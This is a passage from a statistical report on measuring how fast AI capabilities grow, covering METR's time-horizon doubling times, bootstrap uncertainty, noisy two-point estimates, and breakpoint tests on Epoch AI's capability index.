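An error in task lengths distorts the growth estimate less when the series spans more doublings. METR's original tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those doublings would be spurious, or about 8% of the total. The six records in the example span 6.5 doublings, so the same error would account for 15% of their growth. The four records from 2025 span only 2.4 doublings, so it would account for 41%. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about 2025, because nobody had timed people on most of the longer tasks.

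### METR's bootstrap

METR estimates its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which uses random samples of the existing data to imitate the results of repeating the whole study. METR's version is hierarchical, meaning that it samples at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random from the roughly 80 in the set, putting each one back after drawing it. A family contains between 1 and 20 similar tasks. Some families come up several times and others not at all.
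2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts at it.
4. Recalculate the horizon from this sample. For a trend, recalculate all the models' horizons and fit the line again.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this resampling 10,000 times for their trend and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the interval. Drawing whole task families first matters because a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve similar ones. Twenty variants of one problem are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty unrelated problems, and drawing tasks individually would not account for this.

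For individual horizons, METR samples tasks separately for each model. An analyst who wants an interval for the slope should instead apply each sampled set of tasks to every model. Otherwise one model can get an easy sample while another gets a hard one, and the interval will be too wide because it includes error that should mostly cancel out.

The intervals show how much the estimate might change with a new set of similar tasks, so they are too wide for comparing two results on the same tasks. When METR changed harnesses, the new estimates for all five models it compared fell within their old intervals, but a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better in the old harness.

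The bootstrap keeps the list of models fixed, so it doesn't allow for the scatter that the regression's standard error measures. The worked example's interval of 106 to 192 days reflects how far the models lie from the line, while the interval of 107 to 161 days for METR's own trend since 2023 reflects which tasks METR might have used. The two intervals are similar, but neither fully covers both sources of error.

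Another omission is the noise in human task times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long as a result, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would lengthen the doubling time in the worked example from 137 to 142 days, so the correction matters much more for the latest horizon than for the trend. *Think Fast* did include uncertain task times in its bootstrap, and changing the assumed shape of that noise only moved the doubling time from 373 to 368 days.

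METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty about the shape of the success curve. METR tried other reasonable curves, and some lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

### The original fit of March 2025

METR first tried to measure the trend with nine models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks that take people at least a minute. The results covered only two years and five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. The researchers therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, which let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019.

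An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms then gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. A later version of the paper, which includes o3, gives 207 days and an interval from 166 to 240. Unlike the interval in the worked example, these don't extend further above the estimate than below it. The shape of a bootstrap interval depends on the resampled results.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the result depended on their choices. They changed the weighting of task families, removed the machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, replaced release dates with estimated training dates, and rated each task by its fastest or slowest human time. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes. The horizon at 80% success doubled every 213 days, almost the same as at 50%. Giving models partial credit did raise scores a lot, lengthening Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon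 from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. The researchers thought this overstated both recent horizons and the slope, because long tasks offer partial credit more often.

They also worked out how each source of error would affect a forecast of when AI reaches a one-month horizon. Task choice and luck in the attempts mattered most. Together, all the sources gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Halving the starting horizon, o1's 39 minutes, would delay the forecast date by about seven months, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by almost five years. The researchers left out whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work, though they thought these two questions accounted for most of their uncertainty.

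People who extrapolate from this trend often leave out the interval. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted exponentials to a range of AI measures and plotted the doubling times with 95% intervals. But they then used a doubling time of about seven months to project that AI would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings. Even if a horizon does measure capability, METR's interval of 171 to 249 days would give between 10.5 and 15.3 doublings over the same period, or a factor of about 1,400 to 40,000.

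### Why repeating a record adds no evidence

A daily-maximum series repeats the current record every day, so the six METR records become 987 points. GPT-4's score appears 237 times, the score of its November 2023 version appears 476 times, and Claude Opus 4.5's score appears once.

The standard formulas then give a doubling time of 152 days with a 95% interval from 145 to 160. This interval is too narrow because the formulas assume that the 987 points have independent errors, and they don't. If METR's score for the November 2023 GPT-4 is too low, all 476 copies are too low by the same amount. The six records give an estimate of 137 days, which is outside this interval, and a much wider interval of 106 to 192 days.

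Using hourly values would make the mistake more obvious. With 24 times as many points, the standard error would shrink by a factor of nearly five, and the interval would narrow to about 151 to 154 days. The estimate also shifts, because a record counts for more the longer it stands, and two models from 2023 account for over 70% of the daily points.

An analyst with a good reason to use a daily series should compute the interval by resampling whole models and rebuilding the series each time. Kwa and colleagues resampled models as part of their forecast for the one-month horizon. With only six models, though, many samples would contain just three or four different ones, so the interval would be rough.

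Even with one point per record, the points aren't fully independent. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an update of the original, and companies often build new models using the methods of their last ones, so neighbouring records can fall above or below the fitted trend together. This usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives, so the range from 106 to 192 days is probably too narrow. Six records are too few to estimate by how much.

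## Why the two latest records give a noisy doubling time

A two-point estimate needs no curve fitting and changes as soon as a new record appears, which makes it a tempting way to judge the current pace. The four METR records from 2025 give three such estimates:

| Pair of records | Days apart | Doublings | Doubling time | Growth rate (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 50 days | 7.2 |
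| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 137 days | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 188 days | 1.9 |

Taken at face value, these figures show a sharp slowdown, with the growth rate falling by almost three-quarters in nine months.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had slightly surpassed Opus 4.5 in December. After fixing the mistake in its calculations, METR puts Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. That is 1.3 doublings, or a doubling time of 56 days. Within ten weeks, the two-point estimate had gone from the slowest of the year to nearly the fastest. METR's regression on the models since 2023 hardly changed. It gave 131 days in January, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 129 days from the later data.

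The slowdown in the table also depends on which tasks METR used. On the old task set, METR measured o3 at 94 minutes, GPT-5 at 138 and Opus 4.5 at 289. The doubling time therefore fell from 204 days between o3 and GPT-5 to 102 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so progress sped up on the old tasks even though it slowed down on the new ones.

### The error in a two-point estimate

Suppose the measured logarithms of two scores are z₁ and z₂, in doublings, and the models came out Δt days apart. The estimated growth rate is

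ĝ = (z₂ − z₁) / Δt

Each logarithm is the true value plus an error with standard deviation s. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference z₂ − z₁ has variance 2s². Dividing by the gap gives the standard deviation of the growth rate:

SD(ĝ) = s√2 / Δt

Halving the gap therefore doubles the error. The next table assumes a true doubling time of 137 days and an error of half a doubling in each score, which is about what METR's intervals imply.

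| Gap between models | True growth (doublings) | SD of growth rate (doublings per year) | Range of 95% of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.2 | 8.6 | 19 days or longer, or an apparent decline |
| 109 days | 0.8 | 2.4 | 50 days or longer, or an apparent decline |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 0.7 | 90 to 286 days |
| 3 years | 8.0 | 0.2 | 117 to 166 days |

When two models are 109 days apart, the later one scores lower about one time in eight, even though the true trend is rising steadily.

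Converting the growth rate to a doubling time makes the problem worse, because 1/ĝ becomes enormous as ĝ approaches zero and becomes negative when ĝ drops below zero. For example, the two versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes and came out 237 days apart, so the doubling time between them is 16 years. If the later version had scored 3.4 minutes, the doubling time would be −15.5 years, meaning the horizon halves every 15.5 years. That 12-second change in one score only moves the growth rate from 0.06 to −0.06 doublings a year.

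Adding a single model can have a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro held the record for six days before Opus 4.5, but it is missing from METR's January table. Including it gives a doubling time of 699 days from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro and 14 days from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5, instead of 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5 about 15 weeks earlier. Those two results give a doubling time of 430 days, but METR sensibly described the improvement as on trend. A doubling time of seven months would have predicted about 190 minutes, well within METR's interval of 75 to 350 minutes for the new model.

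### What METR's intervals imply for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide if the errors are normally distributed. GPT-5's interval of 117 to 480 minutes spans 2.04 doublings, so its standard error is about 0.52 doublings. Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes spans 2.10 doublings, which gives 0.54. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

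√(0.52² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.75 doublings

The measured difference is 0.58 doublings, with a 95% interval from −0.88 to 2.04. This interval is consistent with any doubling time above 53 days, with no growth, and with a decline.

The apparent acceleration from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is no more certain. Aigazine, a news site, reported METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. If we again treat the errors as independent, the gap between the two models is consistent with any doubling time above about 20 days, and also with no growth at all.

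### Both models face the same tasks

These intervals are too wide for a comparison between models, because much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels when we subtract one logarithm from the other. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

s√(2(1 − ρ))

If s is 0.53, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error from 0.75 to 0.53 doublings, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.33. The 95% interval for the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.84.

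METR's published intervals can't be used to estimate ρ because the bootstrap draws tasks separately for each AI. A paired comparison would use the same draw of tasks for both AIs each time and take the spread of the differences between the logarithms of their estimates as the error. The statistical model Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data suits this approach because it gives each task the same difficulty for every AI.

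Pairing helps, but its benefit is limited. One of the main researchers on METR's original study wrote in METR's note on limitations that error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller". He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He also had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With GPT-5's 138 minutes on the same task set as the starting point, those two values give doubling times of 180 and 73 days, respectively.

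Some errors affect one model much more than another, so they don't cancel. METR compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always solve. Opus 4.6 did better on five, including a machine-learning task that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes. Removing those tasks changes most models' horizons by at most 10%. If that is also true of Opus 4.5, the doubling time between the two models is between 103 and 174 days instead of 56.

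The fitted success curve can also distort one model's horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. No other model's horizon fell substantially. With Opus 4.6 at 9 hours, the doubling time since Opus 4.5 would be 83 days.

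### How a lucky record distorts the gaps on both sides

A score in the middle of the series ends one gap and starts the next. If it is too high by e doublings, growth looks too large by e before it and too small by e after it. When the gaps are equal and the errors are independent and of similar size, neighbouring two-point growth rates have a correlation of −0.5. A fast estimate is therefore often followed by a slow one even when the true growth rate hasn't changed.

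This may explain part of the apparent slowdown in 2025. The log-linear fit to the six records puts o3 at 100 minutes, but METR measured 121. If the true value were 100, the doubling time would be 69 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and 103 days from o3 to GPT-5. Those are much closer together than the 50 and 137 days calculated from METR's measurement.

The rule for records adds to the effect. Imagine four models released 60 days apart with true horizons of 100, 120, 144 and 173 minutes, so the true doubling time is always 228 days. Testers measure three of them correctly but put the second at 160 minutes. The measured doubling time from the first model to the second is then 88 days. The third model, at 144 minutes, doesn't count as a record. The fourth does, but the measured doubling time from the second to the fourth is almost three years, so one overestimate makes steady progress look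 fast at first and then very slow.

Counting only record-setting models also biases growth estimates upward when models come out close together. For the 30-day gap in the table above, true growth is 0.22 doublings. If we keep only the cases in which the later model scores higher, measured growth averages 0.65 doublings, about three times the true figure. The bias is smaller in a real series, because the previous record is often a lucky score too, which makes it harder to beat.

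The two-point estimate also can't show an ongoing slowdown. If no model sets a record for a year, the latest two records stay the same, so the estimate does too.

### The case for using only the end points

There is a serious argument for ignoring everything except two scores, provided that they are the first and the last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They compared two ways of describing noisy exponential progress. In this report's notation, with time in equal steps, the usual regression assumes

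zₜ = z₀ + gt + eₜ

where each error eₜ affects one score and then disappears. A random walk with drift assumes

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + g + nₜ

where g is the drift, or average growth per step, and each shock nₜ permanently moves the level from which later progress continues. A new training method could be a shock of this kind in AI, since companies keep using it in later models. Luck on a particular set of tasks is closer to the temporary error in the regression.

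Under a random walk, the natural estimate of g is the average of the individual changes. When we add up the changes, every score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

[(z₁ − z₀) + (z₂ − z₁) + … + (zₘ − zₘ₋₁)] / m = (zₘ − z₀) / m

If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the first and last scores contain all the information about the average growth rate. The scores in between only help to show how large the shocks are.

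Farmer and Lafond tested this by using only the data available at past dates to forecast later costs that were already on record. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the regression, especially over short periods. They usually estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, because using so few allowed many test forecasts.

Their result supports a long span. If each shock has standard deviation K and we estimate the drift from m changes, the mean squared error of a forecast τ steps ahead is

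K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. For a forecast five steps ahead, the typical error is 5.5K if we use only the latest change, 3.2K if we use five changes and 2.5K if we use twenty. With only one change, we can't estimate K from the series, so we don't know how large the error is.

Published AI scores probably contain both permanent shocks and temporary measurement errors. If K now stands for the size of the shocks per day, scaled so that their variance grows in proportion to time, the standard deviation of a two-point growth rate is

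SD(ĝ) = √(2s² + K²Δt) / Δt

The noise falls as the gap between the two records, Δt, gets longer. The part due to measurement error falls in proportion to 1/Δt, faster than the part due to permanent shocks, which falls in proportion to 1/√Δt.

Most of the precision of the regression on all six records comes from the length of time they span. The first and last, the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, are 986 days and 6.5 doublings apart, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. The regression gives 137 days. If the scatter around the regression line consists of independent errors, estimating the growth rate from only these two records gives a standard error about 25% larger than the regression's. Using only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives one 11 times as large as the regression's.

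Even over a long span, an odd score or date at either end can distort the estimate. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead of the original shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116. Under the random walk, if all the variation between the six records came from permanent shocks, the 95% interval would run from 77 days to over 11 years. That is too wide, since some of the variation is measurement error, but the regression's much narrower interval of 106 to 192 days depends on the errors being temporary.

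### Better ways to estimate recent progress

An analyst can set a minimum span before looking at the latest scores. To keep the standard error of the growth rate below a fraction q of the rate itself, the gap between two scores has to be at least

Δt = √2 · s · T / q

where T is the expected doubling time. With an error of half a doubling, a doubling time of 137 days and a target of 25%, the minimum is 387 days, or nearly three doublings. If the shared tasks give the errors a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 274 days. Permanent shocks would lengthen both figures.

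Fitting a line to every record in the window uses the middle scores to reduce measurement error. It also lets the analyst check whether the result depends on a single model. The doubling time in *Think Fast* was robust to leaving out any one model.

When there are too few records for a useful fit, it helps to average models released close together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 have an average release date of day 738.5 and a geometric mean horizon (the average on a logarithmic scale) of 85 minutes. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the figures are day 931.5 and 262 minutes. The doubling time between the two averages is 119 days. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the growth rate between the averages is 60% smaller than for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 alone, because each average is less noisy and the gap is longer. Adding models that fell just short of the record to each group would reduce the bias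 towards lucky scores, as long as the analyst uses the same rule for both groups.

Better estimates of each model's horizon also make the doubling time less noisy. METR tested several success curves by predicting results on task families that it had left out of the fit. The most accurate curve used the same slope for every model, and METR concluded that estimating separate slopes adds noise without enough benefit. A common slope should therefore make comparisons between neighbouring models more reliable.

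Finally, analysts should report recent progress as a growth rate with an interval. For GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, that would be 1.9 doublings a year, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 7 if the errors are independent. This interval is clearly too wide to support a label such as "slowdown", which isn't obvious from "188 days". Intervals also help readers avoid making too much of the difference between two estimates. Adding longer, multi-step tasks in *Think Fast* shortened the estimated doubling time by about 50 days, to 319, but the new interval of 155 to 612 days is almost the same as the original 167 to 691.

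## Testing whether the recent trend differs from the overall one

METR reports the growth of the time horizon over several windows, all of which end with its latest models:

| Window | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, new task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

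Each window contains the next. On both task sets, the doubling time is shorter for windows that start later, which suggests that progress has sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the same pattern for hacking tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to these tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

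Comparing nested windows is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't measure the size of a change correctly, and the result depends heavily on where the latest window starts.

### Why recent against overall understates a change

The recent records are part of the overall fit, so a faster recent period also makes the overall line steeper. If the trend bends at a breakpoint without jumping, the overall slope is a weighted average of the slopes before and after it:

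g(overall) = (1 − w) · g(earlier) + w · g(recent)

The weight w depends on how much of the time and how many of the records are recent. Suppose the doubling time is 8 months for four years and then 4 months for two years, with records spread evenly. Then w is 0.26 and the overall doubling time is 6.4 months. The recent growth rate is only 1.6 times the overall rate, even though it is twice the earlier rate. If the change comes halfway through the six years, this ratio of recent to overall growth falls to 1.33.

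For example, Epoch AI found that the record on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025, a slope ratio of 1.85. A single line through the same 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year, so comparing the recent slope with the overall one would give a ratio of only 1.42.

Rearranging the formula also gives an estimate of the earlier growth rate from nested figures. If Lyptus's models were spread evenly from 2019 to early 2026 and the trend changed slope at the start of 2024, the doubling time before 2024 was about 12 months. The growth rate would then have risen by a factor of 2.1, rather than the 1.7 obtained by dividing the overall doubling time of 9.8 months by the recent one of 5.7 months.

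Comparing recent records with earlier ones also simplifies the statistics, because the two slopes come from different data. But an earlier period can be a poor baseline. METR used this design for Anthropic's models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one.

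### Where the window starts

METR's windows from 2024 begin with models that were below the long-term trend. On the old task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes fourteen months later. That is an increase of 0.8 doublings, compared with the 2.2 expected at the overall rate of one doubling every 196 days. A line that starts this far below the trend is steep partly because later models caught up with the trend.

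Epoch AI fitted two lines to METR's old time horizons and required them to meet, so the later line couldn't start at a low point of its own. In this fit, the growth rate rose by only 40%, in October 2024. On the same task set, growth since 2024 is 80% faster than growth over the whole period. Comparing a recent period with a longer one that includes it normally understates a change, but here it gives the larger figure because of the date the recent period starts.

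An analyst should pick the starting date for a reason unrelated to the scores and show the result for a few other dates as well.

### The difference between two slopes

The simplest test fits one line to the earlier records and another to the recent ones, and divides the difference between the slopes by its standard error:

t = (b₂ − b₁) / √( SE(b₁)² + SE(b₂)² )

A value beyond about 2 is significant at the 5% level when there are many records, and the threshold is higher when there are few. The formula assumes that the errors in the two periods are independent and that nobody chose the dividing date by looking at the scores.

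The six METR records are too few for this test. Only the two versions of GPT-4 come before 2025, and a line through two points fits perfectly, leaving no residuals from which to calculate a standard error. Taken at face value, the growth rate in 2025 was 49 times the rate between those two models. The four records from 2025 give a doubling time of 120 days, with a 95% interval of 66 to nearly 700 days.

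The 17 ECI records allow a proper test. A natural dividing date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Period | Records | Slope (points a year) | Standard error | Typical residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to May 2024 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| September 2024 to November 2025 | 8 | 13.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

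The difference is 5.2 points a year with a standard error of 1.8, so t is 2.9 and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 9.1. On these assumptions, progress on the ECI sped up.

The size of the speedup is far less certain. Four of the nine earlier records date from the winter of 2021–22, and few benchmark results exist for models that old. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, spans 33 points. If we leave those four out and start with GPT-4, the earlier slope falls from 8.3 to 3.1 points a year, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one rises from 1.6 to 4.3.

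### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published a test in 1960 for whether two separate lines fit significantly better than one. It compares the sums of their squared residuals (RSS):

F = [ (RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2 ] / [ (RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 4) ]

RSS is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are those for the separate lines before and after the chosen date. For the ECI records split at September 2024, the three values are 237, 123 and 10, so F is 5.1. With 17 records, F must exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test rejects the single line.

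Dividing the six METR records at the start of 2025 gives a higher F, 6.7, but it is below the threshold of 19. The threshold is that high because the two lines have four parameters, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for measuring the scatter.

A significant result doesn't necessarily mean that growth got faster. The two lines can differ in height as well as slope, so a single jump followed by growth at the old rate can produce a large F. The test also assumes equal scatter in both periods, but in the ECI records the variance around the earlier line is about ten times that around the later one. Comparing the slopes is safer here because it uses each period's own scatter.

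Both calculations treat the date as fixed in advance, which makes a difference in trend look better supported than it is. September 2024 stands out today partly because scores rose so much after it. An analyst can avoid this problem by writing down the date and the test now, then applying the test to records from the following year.

### Searching for the breakpoint

Epoch AI estimated the breakpoint date from the data by trying 5,000 candidates, excluding the earliest and latest tenths of the dates. For each candidate, it fitted two lines that had to meet at that date. The best fit had its breakpoint at 8 April 2024 and reduced the residual sum of squares from 237 to 138.

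If Epoch AI had named that date in advance, the F statistic for the change in slope would be

(237 − 138) / (138 / 14) = 10.0

and the usual threshold would be 4.6. But a search picks the date at which chance and any real change together look most impressive. Even a perfectly steady trend with random scatter will bend somewhere, so using the usual threshold after a search causes too many false alarms.

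Donald Andrews worked out stricter thresholds in 1993. When one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the approach to several breaks. Their procedure can test one break against none, then two against one, and so on, and it requires a minimum number of observations between breaks.

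Epoch AI's result would pass Andrews's threshold, but his tables are for long series and don't cover regressions on a time trend. With 17 records it is better to simulate the threshold:

1. Generate several thousand artificial series with the same dates, a single straight trend and realistic scatter.
2. Search each series for its best breakpoint in exactly the same way as the real one.
3. Count how often the resulting F is at least 10.

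The simulated scatter should be larger for the early records, as it is in the real data. Otherwise the simulation will underestimate how easily a few badly measured old models can make a straight trend appear to change slope.

A breakpoint search detects whether a break exists more reliably than it dates the break. Epoch AI resampled its data and refitted the lines each time. The 90% interval for the breakpoint was March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1.

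In a 2024 study of the computing power used to train AI models, Epoch AI rejected any breakpoint that left fewer than ten data points on either side. This is a sensible precaution, but a series of 17 records is too short for any breakpoint to meet it.

### Choosing by BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each description of the data by how well it fits, with a penalty for every parameter:

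BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

Here k is the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. With 17 records, each added parameter must improve the fit term by more than 2.8 points to lower the BIC. The single line has two parameters and a BIC of 50.4. The bent line has four parameters, including the breakpoint, and a BIC of 47.0.

A BIC difference of 3.4 points is modest. Epoch AI converts it into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who had thought a steady trend three times as likely as a break should now favour the break by about 1.9 to 1. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each parameter by only 2 points, gives a ratio of 13.5 to 1 from the same data. The penalty for searching for the break date is also debatable. Counting the search as two parameters instead of one shrinks the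 bent line's BIC advantage from 3.4 points to 0.6.

Epoch AI also compared the lines on 2,000 resampled series, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This doesn't mean there is an 80% probability that the break is real. A resample repeats some points and omits others, which makes it easier for a flexible curve to fit accidental patterns. In Epoch AI's study of computing power, for example, a single exponential had a BIC 6.2 points lower than a bent one for notable models, yet the bent one had the lower BIC in 42% of the resampled datasets.

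BIC can only rank the curves it is given. Epoch AI's comparison did not include one that speeds up gradually, so the result favours a bend over a straight line but does not show that the change was sudden.

### Predicting later data

If the pace has really changed, a trend that includes the change should better predict scores left out of the fit. This test can reverse a choice based on BIC. For the computing power used to train Google DeepMind's top models, a trend with a sudden break scored 34 points better on BIC than a simple exponential. Epoch AI then repeatedly fitted the curves to nine-tenths of the models and predicted the rest. The trend with the break had a mean squared error of 1.50, compared with 1.37 for the simple exponential, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential.

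Records from 2026 provide such a test for the ECI. The two fits are based on the 17 records through November 2025. The next table extends them into 2026 and compares them with the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| New record | Release date | Measured ECI | Single line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 |
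| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 |

The bent line is off by at most 1.5 points, while the single line is 3 to 6 points too low. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it updates the index, but this changes the scores of recent record-holders by only about a point. The faster pace therefore lasted at least until June 2026, which is stronger evidence of a change in trend than a Bayes factor of 5.7.

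Epoch AI's study of April 2026 made this kind of test systematic. The researchers fitted eight curves:

- a straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others
- a straight line that could bend once if BIC favoured it
- five curves that speed up smoothly, the fastest of which reaches infinity at a finite date

They used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who updates as new models come out. They fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after the fitted data ended.

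| Measure | First forecast uses data up to | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of several maths benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | No |

Across the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any single measure, several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate.

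WeirdML V2 is a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

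Cross-validation also needs a lot of data. Fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, so most of the study's ECI forecasts overlap, and one model with a surprising score affects many of them. To see how fragile the rankings were, the researchers removed individual observations, or blocks of them from the daily series, and checked whether a different curve ranked first. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

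### One bend or two lines

The bent line changes slope in April 2024, five months before the release of the first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the date of the change ends in August 2024, still before that release. This timing doesn't necessarily mean that something else sped up progress.

The two segments of a bent trend line have to meet. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI fitted a line rising 6 points a year to ten non-reasoning records and a line rising 14 points a year to thirteen reasoning records. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. If we extend it backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. So if scores jumped suddenly in September 2024, a bent line would place the change several months too early.

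The non-reasoning records show signs of an earlier change, though. The best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11.1 points from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 a year later, and neither is a reasoning model. A single slope of 6 points a year hides this difference. Better training methods may already have been helping non-reasoning models in 2024. Or GPT-4 may have been unusually strong for its time, since it scored about 3 points above the non-reasoning line, which makes the following year look flat.

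Epoch AI doesn't claim that reasoning alone caused the acceleration. Within a few months, companies also did more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success) and let models use more computing power for each answer. The reasoning label is also closely tied to release dates, since Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

The choice hardly affects a forecast of the next year, because the recent slope is 14 or 15 points a year either way. It does affect the estimate of how much the pace changed, because a growth rate calculated across a one-time jump will be higher than the rate that follows. The debate over whether Claude Mythos was a single step or part of a steeper trend involves the same distinction.

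### Do the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other?

An acceleration in both measures is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of tasks, but the two results are far from independent. Both series use the same companies' models and release dates, and GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records in both. If GPT-4 was exceptional or o1 came out early, both trends bend in the same direction. The maths index is even less independent of the ECI, because Epoch AI built both largely from its own collection of benchmark results.

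Epoch AI also points out that all three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on these areas, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Naam reports slower growth for OpenAI's internal work, which is consistent with this possibility.

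The agreement between the measures is more useful for ruling out biases that might affect only one of them. For example, METR's horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks, while the ECI doesn't use human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain task times and failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling times by less than 10%, which is small compared with the difference between 196 and 89 days. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short, and recent growth would be even faster than METR's figures show.

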